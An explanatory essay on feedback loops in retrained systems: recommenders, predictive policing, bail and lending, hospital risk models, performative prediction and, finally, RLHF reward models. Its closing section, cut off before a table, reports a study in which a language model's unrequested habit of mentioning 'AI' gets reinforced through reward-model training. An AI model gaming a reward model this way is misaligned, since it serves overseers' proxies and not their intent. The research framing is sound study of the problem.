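Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users, with ten new items arriving at each step, and averaged the results over ten random starts. They compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and with an ideal one given every user's true preferences. In one version, they trained each recommender once, after 50 steps of random recommendations, and ran it for another 50. In the other, they trained it after 10 steps and retrained it at each of the remaining 90.

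The study paired each user with the one the recommender considered most similar, then measured how similar their choices were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. When the recommender was trained only once, similarity rose slightly above the ideal recommender's level and then fell back. When it was retrained repeatedly, similarity kept rising without a matching gain in how much users enjoyed their choices. The users who lost the most enjoyment compared with ideal recommendations also tended to be those whose choices had become most similar to their partner's. In a preliminary trial, weighting the data made choices both less similar and more enjoyable.

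Pagan and colleagues built nearly all of the effect in one of their loops into their assumptions. They assumed that recommending an item raises the chance of a click by 20% and that withholding it lowers the chance by as much, and the model's estimates of people's interest ended up about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other. Chaney and colleagues also built in a good deal. Their simulated users pick exactly one item at every step, never leave, never change their tastes and prefer items near the top of the list, so recommendations were bound to affect their choices. But they didn't build in the difference between training once and training repeatedly, since the users followed the same rules in both versions. They also report that the results held under other assumptions about the effect of rank.

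The choice of measure mattered more. *T-RECS* (2021), which presents a general tool for such simulations, describes a replication with 400 trials per recommender that gave broadly the same result, with much more similarity under repeated training. But in *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) paired users by their true preferences instead of by the recommender's estimates, which changed one line among hundreds of lines of code. Two of the common recommenders then made users less similar than the ideal one did.

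The two findings are compatible. An ideal recommender gives people with the same tastes the same items, so their choices should overlap a lot. A recommender that misjudges their tastes will reduce that overlap. Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random and found that every recommender except the random one made their choices more similar than ideal recommendations would. Retrained recommenders may therefore make users' choices too similar overall, but not similar enough among users who share tastes.

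Other simulations seem to contradict each other. Winecoff and colleagues compared four studies of "filter bubbles", in which users see an ever narrower range of content. Two studies attributed the narrowing to the feedback loop, and two to users' own preferences. One of the latter two found that recommendations can stop a person's choices from narrowing, but also that they made different users more similar to one another, which agrees with Chaney and colleagues. The four studies differed in so many ways that Winecoff and colleagues could not tell which difference explained the disagreement. *T-RECS* surveyed 14 simulation studies and found them no more consistent, with each using its own measures.

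Shared simulation software alone won't solve this. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) lists five simulators that recommender researchers have used, and notes that simulations depend on assumptions about user behavior. Even *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020), which relies heavily on simulation and recommends it for catching problems before deployment, warns against assuming that good performance in simulation will carry over to real users.

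### Which remedies have faced real users

Stoecker and colleagues searched for remedies that researchers had tried over repeated retraining or on live users. They kept 24 of 347 papers, and 22 of those were about recommenders. Seventeen of the 24 remedies changed how the model learns or makes predictions, and five of those 17 reweighted the data.

Fourteen of the studies used only simulations, seven used only A/B tests and three used both. Of the ten that ran A/B tests, seven reported only measures of performance, such as click rates. The other three measured fairness, for example how evenly users' attention was spread across items. A higher click rate doesn't show that a remedy has weakened the loop, since a system can get more clicks while showing a narrower range of items.

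Stoecker and colleagues point out that a feedback loop can also help by bringing a good item to more people, but that the difficulty is telling whether an item became popular because it is good or because the system chose to show it.

Live tests can also miss effects that build up over time. Stoecker and colleagues cite simulations in which remedies worked at first but failed in the long run, so a remedy could pass a short test and later stop working. And if the old and new systems both retrain on the same pool of clicks during a test, each learns partly from what the other showed. The new system may then do well because the old one is still showing items that the new one would have dropped.

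## Police patrols directed by records of earlier patrols

Place-based crime prediction uses records of past incidents to decide where police should patrol. PredPol, reportedly the most widely used such system in the United States, used only the type, place and time of each recorded crime. In its model, which came from earthquake research, each recorded crime temporarily raised the predicted crime rate at that location, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. According to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), the software marked 500-by-500-foot boxes on a map for each shift, and the company advised officers to spend their free patrol time in them.

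Some crime records come from residents' reports, and others from officers who discover crime on patrol. Residents can report crime from anywhere, but officers can discover it only where they patrol. Each discovery adds a record that makes another patrol in the same place more likely.

### Drug crime in Oakland

To find out how far police records differ from actual crime, researchers need a measure of crime that doesn't come from the police. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, chose drug crime because a US health survey asks people about their drug use. They built a synthetic population that matched the demographics of Oakland, California, and used the survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests in 2010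 as the rest of the city.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on police drug-crime records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. This disparity came entirely from the historical records, because the predictions hadn't yet affected the data. To simulate the feedback loop, they increased observed crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent patrols and included the extra crimes in later training data. The algorithm's predictions increasingly concentrated crime in the places it had already targeted. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation doesn't show how much extra crime real patrols would find.

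Lum answered several objections to the study in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016). One was that people don't always use drugs where they live. Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, not dealing. Another was that PredPol didn't predict drug crime. She replied that the study used drug crime because independent data on it existed, and that the argument applied to any crime the police record unevenly. The Markup later found four police agencies that had used PredPol to predict drug crimes, against the company's advice.

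### Why more patrols don't correct the records

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied the loop with an urn model, in which coloured balls stand for crime records. Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, but A starts with 60 records and B with 40. Each day an officer visits one district, chosen at random in proportion to the records, and each visit adds one record for that district. If A has n of the N records, its expected share after the next visit is

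(n + n/N)/(N + 1) = n/N

so the expected share stays at 60% however long the patrols continue. In any single run, the share settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution. Here that value has a 95% chance of being between about 50% and 69%. If the districts had started with 6 and 4 records, the range would be 30% to 86%.

Every record is accurate, and the number of discoveries per visit is the same in both districts. District A has more new records only because police visit it more often, and the model doesn't adjust for the difference in visits.

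Now suppose a visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. Ensign and colleagues show that B's share then approaches 100%, whatever the starting records. Each district's records grow in proportion to their current number, and B's growth rate is always 1.1 times A's, so the ratio of B's records to A's keeps rising.

This can be extremely slow. If B starts with 40 records to A's 60, and chance is ignored, B takes about 180 years of daily visits to catch up. The drift can be much faster if the model discards old records, as PredPol did by training on a limited period. In one simulation, Ensign and colleagues used the two Oakland districts with the most recorded drug crime and gave each record a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The first district's correct share of patrols was 56.7%, but within 1,000 days the model was sending it practically all of them. Discarding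 records also does harm when the districts have equal crime, because the share can drift at random until one district has no records left and gets no more visits.

### Filtering the discoveries

Ensign and colleagues' correction leaves the prediction software unchanged and filters its input. It keeps each discovery with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. Let s be A's share, and λA and λB the chances that a visit to each district turns up a crime. The expected numbers of records kept per day are

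A: s · λA · (1 − s)

B: (1 − s) · λB · s

The factor s(1 − s) appears in both, so new records arrive in the ratio λA to λB, wherever the patrols go. In the equal-crime example, A gets 60 of the first 100 visits and the filter keeps 40% of its discoveries, while B gets 40 visits and the filter keeps 60%. Both products are 24, so A and B add records at the same expected rate. It would take about 1,800 visits to bring A's share down to 51%. With discovery rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, B's share would settle at 52.4% instead of 100%.

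This is a version of inverse-propensity weighting that discards records instead of changing their weights. It can waste a lot of data. If A gets 90% of the visits and crime is equal in both areas, the filter throws away 82% of all discoveries. When Ensign and colleagues tried it on PredPol's algorithm in simulation, the predictions fluctuated noisily around the correct ratio.

The correction requires each district to have a known, non-zero chance of a visit. It also assumes that discoveries per visit are proportional to actual crime and that patrols don't change the amount of crime. If officers stop more people in A and so record twice as many offences per visit there, A's share will settle at two thirds even if crime is equal. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when discoveries don't track crime.

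### What residents' reports change

Residents' reports reach the police wherever the patrols are. Let w be the weight the model gives to reports and 1 − w the weight it gives to discoveries, and suppose for now that both reflect actual crime. If A's share of patrols is x, the average additions per visit are

A: (1 − w)·λA·x + w·λA

B: (1 − w)·λB·(1 − x) + w·λB

The share stops changing when A's share of the new records equals x. If crime is equal in both areas, this happens at 50% for any positive w, so even a few reports eventually correct the initial 60–40 split.

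If the rates are 10% and 11% and reports and discoveries have equal weight, B's share settles at 53.6%, close to the correct 52.4%. If reports have a tenth of the total weight, it settles at 62.4%. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports reduce the runaway effect without removing it, but by their formula the remaining error can be small. Their filter can remove this error if applied only to discoveries.

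However, reports are biased too. The Markup cites US government figures showing that victims reported 40% of violent crimes and less than a third of property crimes in 2020. White victims were less likely to report violent crime than Black or Latino victims, and people on higher incomes reported less often than people on low incomes. If crime is equal but residents report 40% of it in A and 35% in B, A will have 53% of the reports, and correcting for patrols won't change that. The recorded location can also be misleading. According to NACDL's *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by US defence lawyers, police in Hagerstown cancelled their software in 2018 after a study found that crimes reported at a police station had skewed the predictions.

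### Evidence from real patrols

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. The team included founders of PredPol. Each day between late 2011 and early 2013, officers were randomly given a map from either the algorithm or a human analyst, without knowing which. Crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm was better. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests inside the marked boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, but arrests per crime did not rise, which the researchers took as a sign that the algorithm had found places with more crime.

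The trial is good evidence that replacing these analysts with the algorithm did not change who was arrested, but much weaker evidence about feedback. Algorithm days and analyst days both added to the same police records, so a loop that built up over months could have affected both maps. Dividing arrests by recorded crimes could also hide a loop in which patrols increase both. The predictions in the trial covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims often report themselves, so any loop was probably weak. Brantingham and colleagues warned that pessimism may be warranted for systems that use arrests or crimes that officers have discretion over.

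The Markup (2021) analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 US police agencies. Neighbourhoods with more predictions tended to have more Black and Latino residents. In the 11 places that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had made a prediction that day. This may mean the predictions made little difference to policing, but almost no department would say where its officers had gone. The data therefore can't confirm that the full loop, from prediction to patrol to new record, operated in these cities.

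PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told The Markup that the software used crimes reported by victims to direct scarce police resources to the neighbourhoods most at risk. Experts and police said the data also included incidents reported by officers. PredPol's founders had acknowledged in 2018 that such algorithms can create a feedback loop, and had designed a version that spread patrols more evenly. The company didn't adopt that version, which MacDonald said would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. The founders had also found it less accurate, but they measured accuracy against later crime reports, which may share the bias of the earlier ones. A deputy police chief in Elgin, Illinois, which had stopped using PredPol, called the software "bias-by-proxy", while police in Decatur, Georgia, said it helped them use patrols more efficiently.

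Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz and Oakland banned predictive policing soon afterwards, as *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* recounts. But the technology has survived. Momi reports that the gunshot detector maker SoundThinking acquired PredPol's successor, Geolitica, in 2023 and integrated its software into its own products. SoundThinking's *SafetySmart Platform for Law Enforcement* still advertises a patrol tool, ResourceRouter. New York's police began using their own system in 2013 and still used it in 2024, according to the University of Michigan's STPP (2024), a public policy programme. *Fighting Pre-Crime?* (Spitler, 2026) describes vendors still promising American police that their software can pinpoint likely crime locations.

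Amnesty International UK reported in February 2025 that at least 32 police forces in Britain had used geographic prediction tools, and called for a ban. The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that policing draws on a wide range of data (National Technology News, *UK police accused of using ‘racist’ prediction tools*). In August 2025, the UK government announced that it wanted an AI crime map of England and Wales in use by 2030. A £50 million programme launched in April 2026 included a second phase of the map's development.

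### When a decision hides its own outcome

Police can send an officer to a neglected district and see what happens, but a court that jails a defendant before trial never finds out whether that person would have returned to court without committing another offence. Researchers call such data selective labels because the decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that bail decisions therefore hide some of the outcomes that courts' risk-assessment tools are meant to predict.

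*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining can go badly wrong even if people never change their behaviour. In lending terms, suppose every applicant would repay, but the model lends only to one of two types, which makes up a tenth of applicants. All the loans are repaid, so retraining strengthens the model's preference for that type as far as its settings allow. If it had trained on everyone's outcomes, it would have learned to lend to both types. Weighting the observed loans can't correct this, because the rejected type had no chance of getting one.

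Randomising some decisions would supply the missing outcomes. A lender can approve a few applicants it would normally refuse and accept the losses when some default, although borrowers who can't repay may also suffer. Releasing apparently dangerous defendants by lottery would put other people at risk, and few courts would accept it.

Courts may already have a substitute, since some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random. Of every 100 defendants, a strict judge releases 60, of whom 9 reoffend, and a lenient judge releases 80, of whom 15 reoffend. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, the 20 extra defendants account for the 6 extra reoffenders, so 30% of them reoffend. The judge serves as an instrumental variable, like the random part of the thermostat's heating. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*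 (2023) develops this approach and examines its limits. The approach gives no information about the 20 defendants whom both judges would jail, and it fails if judges also influence reoffending in other ways, such as through the conditions they set for release.

The reoffending rate for all 100 defendants must lie between 15%, if none of those 20 would reoffend, and 35%, if all of them would. Valdrighi and colleagues use bounds of this kind to train a model against a pessimistic estimate of the loss on rejected applicants. They prove a limit on how far each retraining step can be from the result complete data would give, and this limit grows with the share of applicants rejected and the width of the bounds. In their lending experiments, the method performed almost as well as training on everyone's outcomes. Repayment probabilities can always be bounded between 0 and 1, but narrower bounds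 require outside knowledge or assumptions about people who never got a loan.

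## Hospital risk models retrained after doctors acted on them

Unlike a lender that has refused a loan, a hospital sees what happens to its patients, but its doctors may have changed the outcome. Suppose a model predicts that a patient's kidneys are about to fail, and prompt treatment saves them. The hospital's records now show alarming test results followed by healthy kidneys. A model trained on many such records will learn that those test results are fairly harmless.

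In a hypothetical group of patients, the risk of a bad outcome is 40% without treatment and 20% with it. Doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. The first model was trained on earlier patients who did not get the treatment, and it correctly predicts 40%. Doctors therefore treat the whole group, and 20% have the bad outcome. Engineers retrain the model on these patients, and it now predicts 20%. That is below 30%, so doctors stop treating the group and the risk returns to 40%. After the next retraining, the model predicts 40% again, doctors resume treatment, and the cycle repeats. Whenever doctors are not treating the group, 20 in every 100 patients have a bad outcome that treatment would have prevented.

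The second model's 20% prediction is correct for its training data, in which doctors treated the patients because of an earlier prediction of 40%. But the doctors read the 20% as the risk without treatment.

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019) that the better a model and the treatment work, the faster the model will seem to deteriorate. Hospitals usually refit a deteriorating model, but Lenert and colleagues said this may not be the most effective response.

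### What happens after many updates

In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) worked out the long-run effect of naive updating, their term for replacing a risk score with a new one fitted to the latest data. Let ρ be the current prediction for one kind of patient, and h(ρ) the risk that results when doctors act on it. With plenty of data, the next prediction is h(ρ). Doctors do more for patients with higher scores, so h falls as ρ rises. If h falls smoothly, exactly one prediction equals the risk that results when doctors act on it.

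Liley and colleagues proved that the predictions converge to this value if the doctors' response to the score and the effect of that response on risk are both gentle enough. If the slope of h at that value is −1 or steeper, the predictions end up alternating between two values.

Suppose the hospital in the example replaces its cut-off with a sliding scale. It treats nobody at a predicted risk of 10%, everybody at 50%, and a proportionate share in between. Then

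h(ρ) = 0.45 − 0.5ρ

and successive predictions are 40%, 25%, 32.5% and 28.75%, settling at 30%. Half the patients then get treatment, and the group's risk is 30%, as predicted. If the scale runs from 20% to 40% instead, h(ρ) is 0.6 − ρ, and the predictions alternate between 40% and 20% again.

Predictions that have settled down can still be a poor guide to treatment. Suppose there is a second group of the same size, whose risk is 35% with or without treatment. On the wider scale, the hospital treats 62.5% of this group but only 50% of the first group, whose risk treatment would halve. Liley and colleagues show more generally that naive updating can fail to minimise bad outcomes for a given treatment budget, even when it converges.

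### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general framework for such problems. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Here θ denotes a model's parameters, D(θ) the distribution of data that results from deploying the model, and ℓ(z; θ) the model's loss, or prediction error, on a data point z.

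A model θₛ is stable if it has the lowest average loss on the data it produces:

θₛ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z from D(θₛ)

Retraining leaves such a model unchanged. A model θₒ is optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data which that other model would produce:

θₒ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z from D(θ)

In the first definition the data stay fixed while θ varies, and in the second they change with θ.

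A medical version of an example in their paper shows that the two can differ. Two equal-sized groups of patients have survival rates of 70% and 30%. The model predicts 0.5 + θ for the first group and 0.5 − θ for the second. Staff give more attention to patients with better prospects, which changes the actual rates to 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ. Each retraining replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.2θ, so θ converges to 0.25. This stable model correctly predicts survival rates of 75% and 25%.

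If the loss is the squared error, though, the optimal θ is 1/3. That model predicts 83% and 17%, while the actual rates are about 77% and 23%. Its average loss is 0.183, against 0.188 for the stable model. Its exaggerated predictions match the actual rates less closely, but they push outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict. The model is optimal only in prediction error, and it is worse for the weaker group, whose survival falls from 25% to 23%.

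*Outside the Echo Chamber*, by Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), stresses that stable models can be far from optimal and develops methods that aim for the optimum directly. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), neither stability nor optimality implies the other in general.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

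ε < γ/β

The three symbols have these meanings:

- ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model. If the parameters of two models are a distance d apart, the distributions they produce are at most εd apart. The distance between distributions is the average distance one would have to move the data points to turn one into the other.
- β is an upper limit on how fast the gradient of the loss (its slope with respect to θ) changes as θ or the data change.
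- γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum as θ varies.

Each retraining multiplies the distance between any two candidate models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point. If it is 1 or more, there are cases in which retraining never converges. Perdomo and colleagues also proved that a stable model and an optimal one are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data.

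For a single group of patients and squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. On the hospital's wider scale, ε is 0.5, and each retraining halves the distance to 30%. On the narrower scale, ε is 1 and the predictions alternate. With a sharp cut-off, no ε is large enough, because moving the prediction from 30% to 30.1% changes the group's risk by 20 percentage points. In a model with many kinds of patients, a small change in the parameters may move only a few of them across the cut-off, so retraining could still converge.

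### Harmful predictions that come true

When a treatment is scarce or hard on the patient, doctors may reserve it for people who are likely to do well. A pessimistic prediction then helps cause the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. A model gives a patient with lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital requires at least 10%, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After several years of such decisions, the retrained model estimates the chance at zero. Like the shop's self-confirming demand estimate, this prediction is correct under the policy it leads to, even if ECMO has since improved enough to save such patients.

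The problem is older than machine learning. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, discuss coma patients who die because doctors predicted a poor outcome and withdrew life support. If the prediction was wrong, the patient's death still makes it look correct.

A model can look better on standard tests even when using it harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy and reserves it for patients the model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation, so these are the patients who would have benefited from it.

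In an invented example, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months, with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive if treated and 20% if not. The usual measure of how well a model tells patients apart is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. With equal numbers of both tumours, the AUC is 0.60 when everyone gets radiotherapy. It rises to 0.71 when patients with fast-growing tumours no longer get radiotherapy, because fewer of them survive and the gap between the two groups widens.

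The AUC can also make a useful model look worse. If doctors use a model to find patients with a 40% risk and reduce that risk to 20%, while an equally large group stays at 10%, the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. A hospital that judged the model only by its AUC might withdraw it even though it was saving lives.

Calibration, the match between predicted and observed risks, is more informative here. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours, but the centre observes 20%. Retraining would change the prediction to 20% and remove this warning sign. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed outcomes, because either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only where treatment has no effect. Their proofs assume a single yes-or-no feature and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no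 one.

Balcarcel and colleagues criticise US and European regulators for focusing mainly on predictive performance when their guidance includes monitoring after deployment. They add that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for medical prediction models, doesn't require developers to report how predictions and the treatments that follow might affect later performance.

### Simulations with real patient records

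*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated this kind of self-fulfilling loop. The simulation used 31,269 intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, about 10% of them from patients who died. It assumed that whenever the model wrongly predicted death, doctors switched the patient to palliative care and the patient died. The false alarm then entered the training data as a correct prediction.

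The researchers set the model's alarm threshold so that 20% of survivors would trigger a false alarm, and reset it after every update to keep that rate. They had to use records that already contained the altered outcomes. On a separate set of unaltered records, the false-alarm rate kept rising over about 50 updates. The AUC barely changed, because the model still ranked patients in much the same order.

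In another test, a model trained on the earliest records and never updated did better than one retrained every year when the feedback loop was present, but yearly retraining was clearly better without the loop. Refitting on all the data was among the best ways to update the model. Refitting on only the past year's data was among the worst, although earlier research had recommended it for keeping up with changes in hospital records. The loop was considerably weaker when doctors were sceptical of the model. The main results assume that doctors act on every false prediction of death and that every such patient dies, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its likely size.

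Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated successful warnings using data on 130,000 patients from New York and Boston. They divided the Boston records into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict death, and applied it to the next. They then changed a share of the correctly predicted deaths to survivals, as if doctors had prevented them, and retrained the model.

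The researchers set the models to catch 90% of deaths and measured specificity, the share of survivors for whom the model raises no alarm. Even when only 5% of correct alerts saved a life, one retraining reduced specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity was 0.60 without interventions, 0.48 when 5% of correct alerts saved a life, and 0.41 when half did.

Prevented deaths may not explain all of this. Vaid and colleagues also assumed that doctors would neglect up to 1% of the patients the model correctly classed as low-risk, and that these patients would die. If a tenth of all patients die, as in Adam and colleagues' data, this neglect changes roughly as many outcomes as the 5% of alerts that save a life. That would help explain why most of the damage appears at the lowest intervention rate and why raising that rate tenfold adds fairly little.

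A model can also distort the data used to train a different model. In a second simulation, Vaid and colleagues first deployed a model that predicted kidney injury, which can lead to death. Of 1,074 deaths in the data for a later mortality model, 404 followed a kidney injury. When half of the correct kidney alerts worked, 185 of those deaths no longer appeared in the data, and the mortality model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. In a third simulation, two models ran at once, and acting on one model's prediction could make the other's out of date. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), each model reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

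### Ways to recover the untreated risk

The most direct remedy is to record who got treatment and model the risk patients would have had without it. Lenert and colleagues recommended including treatments in the model, and Balcarcel and colleagues call the general approach prediction under intervention. In the 40% example, an analyst who knows from a randomised trial that treatment halves the risk can double the observed 20% to recover the untreated risk of 40%.

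Without such a trial, the analyst needs comparable patients who went untreated. If doctors follow every alert, there aren't any. If they override some, the untreated patients may differ from the treated ones in ways that weren't recorded. Suppose doctors leave 10% of the group untreated because those patients look healthier, and 25% of those untreated patients have the bad outcome. A model trained on them would predict a 25% risk for everyone in the group, and doctors would again stop treating them.

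Simpler corrections have the same weakness. Vaid and colleagues tried marking patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction, and also tried dropping those patients from the data. Neither correction fully restored performance, and neither made a noticeable difference at high intervention rates in the kidney simulation. Even these corrections require the hospital to know which predictions doctors acted on. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to start tracking the patients affected.

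Liley and colleagues also propose keeping the old scores alongside each new one. In the example, doctors would still treat because of the first model's 40%, and would read the second model's 20% as the risk that remains after treatment. Since 20% is below the cut-off, they would add no further treatment. This stops the cycle, but the list of scores and treatments grows with every update, and in some of their simulations the predictions became chaotic.

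With a hold-out group, the hospital doesn't have to guess what would have happened without the score. It chooses some patients at random and doesn't calculate a score for them, so their outcomes show the risk under ordinary care. With 400 such patients, it could estimate a 40% risk to within about 5 percentage points. Liley and colleagues note that comparing this group with everyone else also works like a clinical trial of the score.

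In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers randomly assign hospitals or teams to use the model or go without it, then compare patient outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best test of whether a model is safe to deploy. It would reveal the harm in the radiotherapy example, which was not visible in the AUC. The hospitals without the model can also supply training data unaffected by it, but only while the trial lasts.

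Adam and colleagues rule out making the predictions themselves partly random, arguing that clinicians would stop trusting a model that gave two similar patients different predictions.

### Is it ethical to withhold a warning?

Hold-out groups and trials both deprive some patients of a warning that might save them. In the example, the 400 held-out patients would have about 80 more bad outcomes than if doctors had treated them. Liley and colleagues acknowledge that these patients lose any benefit of the score and call for careful thought about the ethics, but don't settle the question.

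One reply is that nobody knows whether the warning helps until a trial has tested it. A model can predict well and still lead doctors to treat the wrong patients, as in the radiotherapy example. Giving the warning to everyone at once leaves no comparison group that could reveal the harm. Balcarcel and colleagues criticise the rush to build models into hospital software and the assumption behind it that doing so carries no risk. But they concede that trials are often expensive, complicated or unethical, and can take so long that the model is out of date by the end.

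This is a good argument for testing a new model, but it weakens once a trial has shown that the model saves lives. A permanent hold-out group would then deny some patients a proven benefit to keep the model from influencing their data. The hospital could instead use the trial's estimate of the treatment effect to work out the untreated risk, as long as that estimate remains valid.

The ethics are different when a model's predictions lead doctors to withhold treatment. Learning whether the model is wrong then means treating some patients for whom it predicts a poor outcome, which may use scarce resources but gives those patients a chance to benefit. Some of this evidence may already exist. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests looking for cases in which doctors had no AI prediction or treated the patient despite a poor one, and giving less weight in training to outcomes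 that earlier predictions influenced.

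## Reward models trained on the answers of the model they will train

When engineers train a chatbot on human judgements, raters judge only the answers they are shown, which usually come from the chatbot itself. The engineers therefore have no equivalent of the cases a hospital can look for, in which doctors treated patients against a model's advice.

In a typical round of RLHF, the chatbot writes two or more answers to each of several thousand prompts, and raters say which is better. Engineers train a reward model on the resulting pairs of chosen and rejected answers, then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting version.

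Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the chance that a rater picks y₁ over y₂ is

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

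This loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

Only differences between scores matter here, so adding 5 points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that scores can be meaningfully compared only between answers, or features of answers, that are connected by similar comparisons.

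### Two features that always occur together

Suppose an answer's score depends on two features: whether it is good (q = 1) or poor (q = 0), and whether it has some stylistic habit (s = 1) or not (s = 0):

r = aq + bs

Raters care only about quality, so the true values are a = 2 and b = 0. But in this chatbot's answers, quality and the habit always occur together. Every informative pair therefore compares a good answer with the habit to a poor answer without it, and the score gap is a + b. Raters choose the good answer 88% of the time, which shows only that a + b = 2. The values a = 0 and b = 2, which would mean that raters care only about the habit, fit just as well. Collecting more of these pairs would not separate a from b, and the controller that revealed only bg − a had the same problem.

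If training favours small weights, as many methods do, it will produce a = b = 1. The reward model then predicts that raters choosing between two equally good answers would pick the one with the habit 73% of the time, when they would actually split evenly.

To estimate b, engineers need pairs in which the habit and quality don't vary together, such as two equally good answers of which only one has the habit. With n pairs like that, the standard error of b is about 2/√n when b is near zero. This is about 0.6 with ten such pairs and 0.06 with a thousand, however many ordinary pairs there are.

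Features in real data are rarely perfectly correlated, but a strong correlation can still harm a reward model. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) trained reward models on answers rated for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated the preferences from a known formula, ¼ truthfulness plus ¾ instruction-following, and varied the correlation between the two ratings in the training data. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new answers with the same correlation fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, but accuracy on answers where the two ratings conflicted fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. A test on data like the training data would therefore have missed most of the damage. The answers came from UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset in which the overall correlation between the two ratings is 0.63.

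They also studied confounding by the rater's purpose. In one well-known dataset, raters who judged helpfulness had mostly asked for help, while raters who judged harmlessness had tried to provoke harmful answers. Reward models trained on this data were less than 55% accurate at predicting how each group would judge the other's prompts, even though the researchers told the models which standard to apply.

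Comparisons can mix up raters' preferences and habits, as well as quality and style. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) assumes that a rater's choice depends on the difference in reward, how much attention the rater pays to it, and a default choice. If raters pick an answer 73% of the time, they may be attentive and think it somewhat better, or inattentive and in the habit of picking answers that look like it. The paper proves that comparisons alone can't distinguish these cases, whatever the size of the reward model.

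### A keyword that spread through training

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested how much such a link can strengthen a habit that nobody asked for. They first trained a language model so that its better answers tended to mention the word "AI", whatever the question, and its poorer ones didn't.

They then followed the usual steps. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, ranked them by helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst answers formed a pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on these pairs. To apply it, they used best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The second row of the table shows what would happen if each answer had the same 45.4% chance of containing the keyword and the selection always took one that did:

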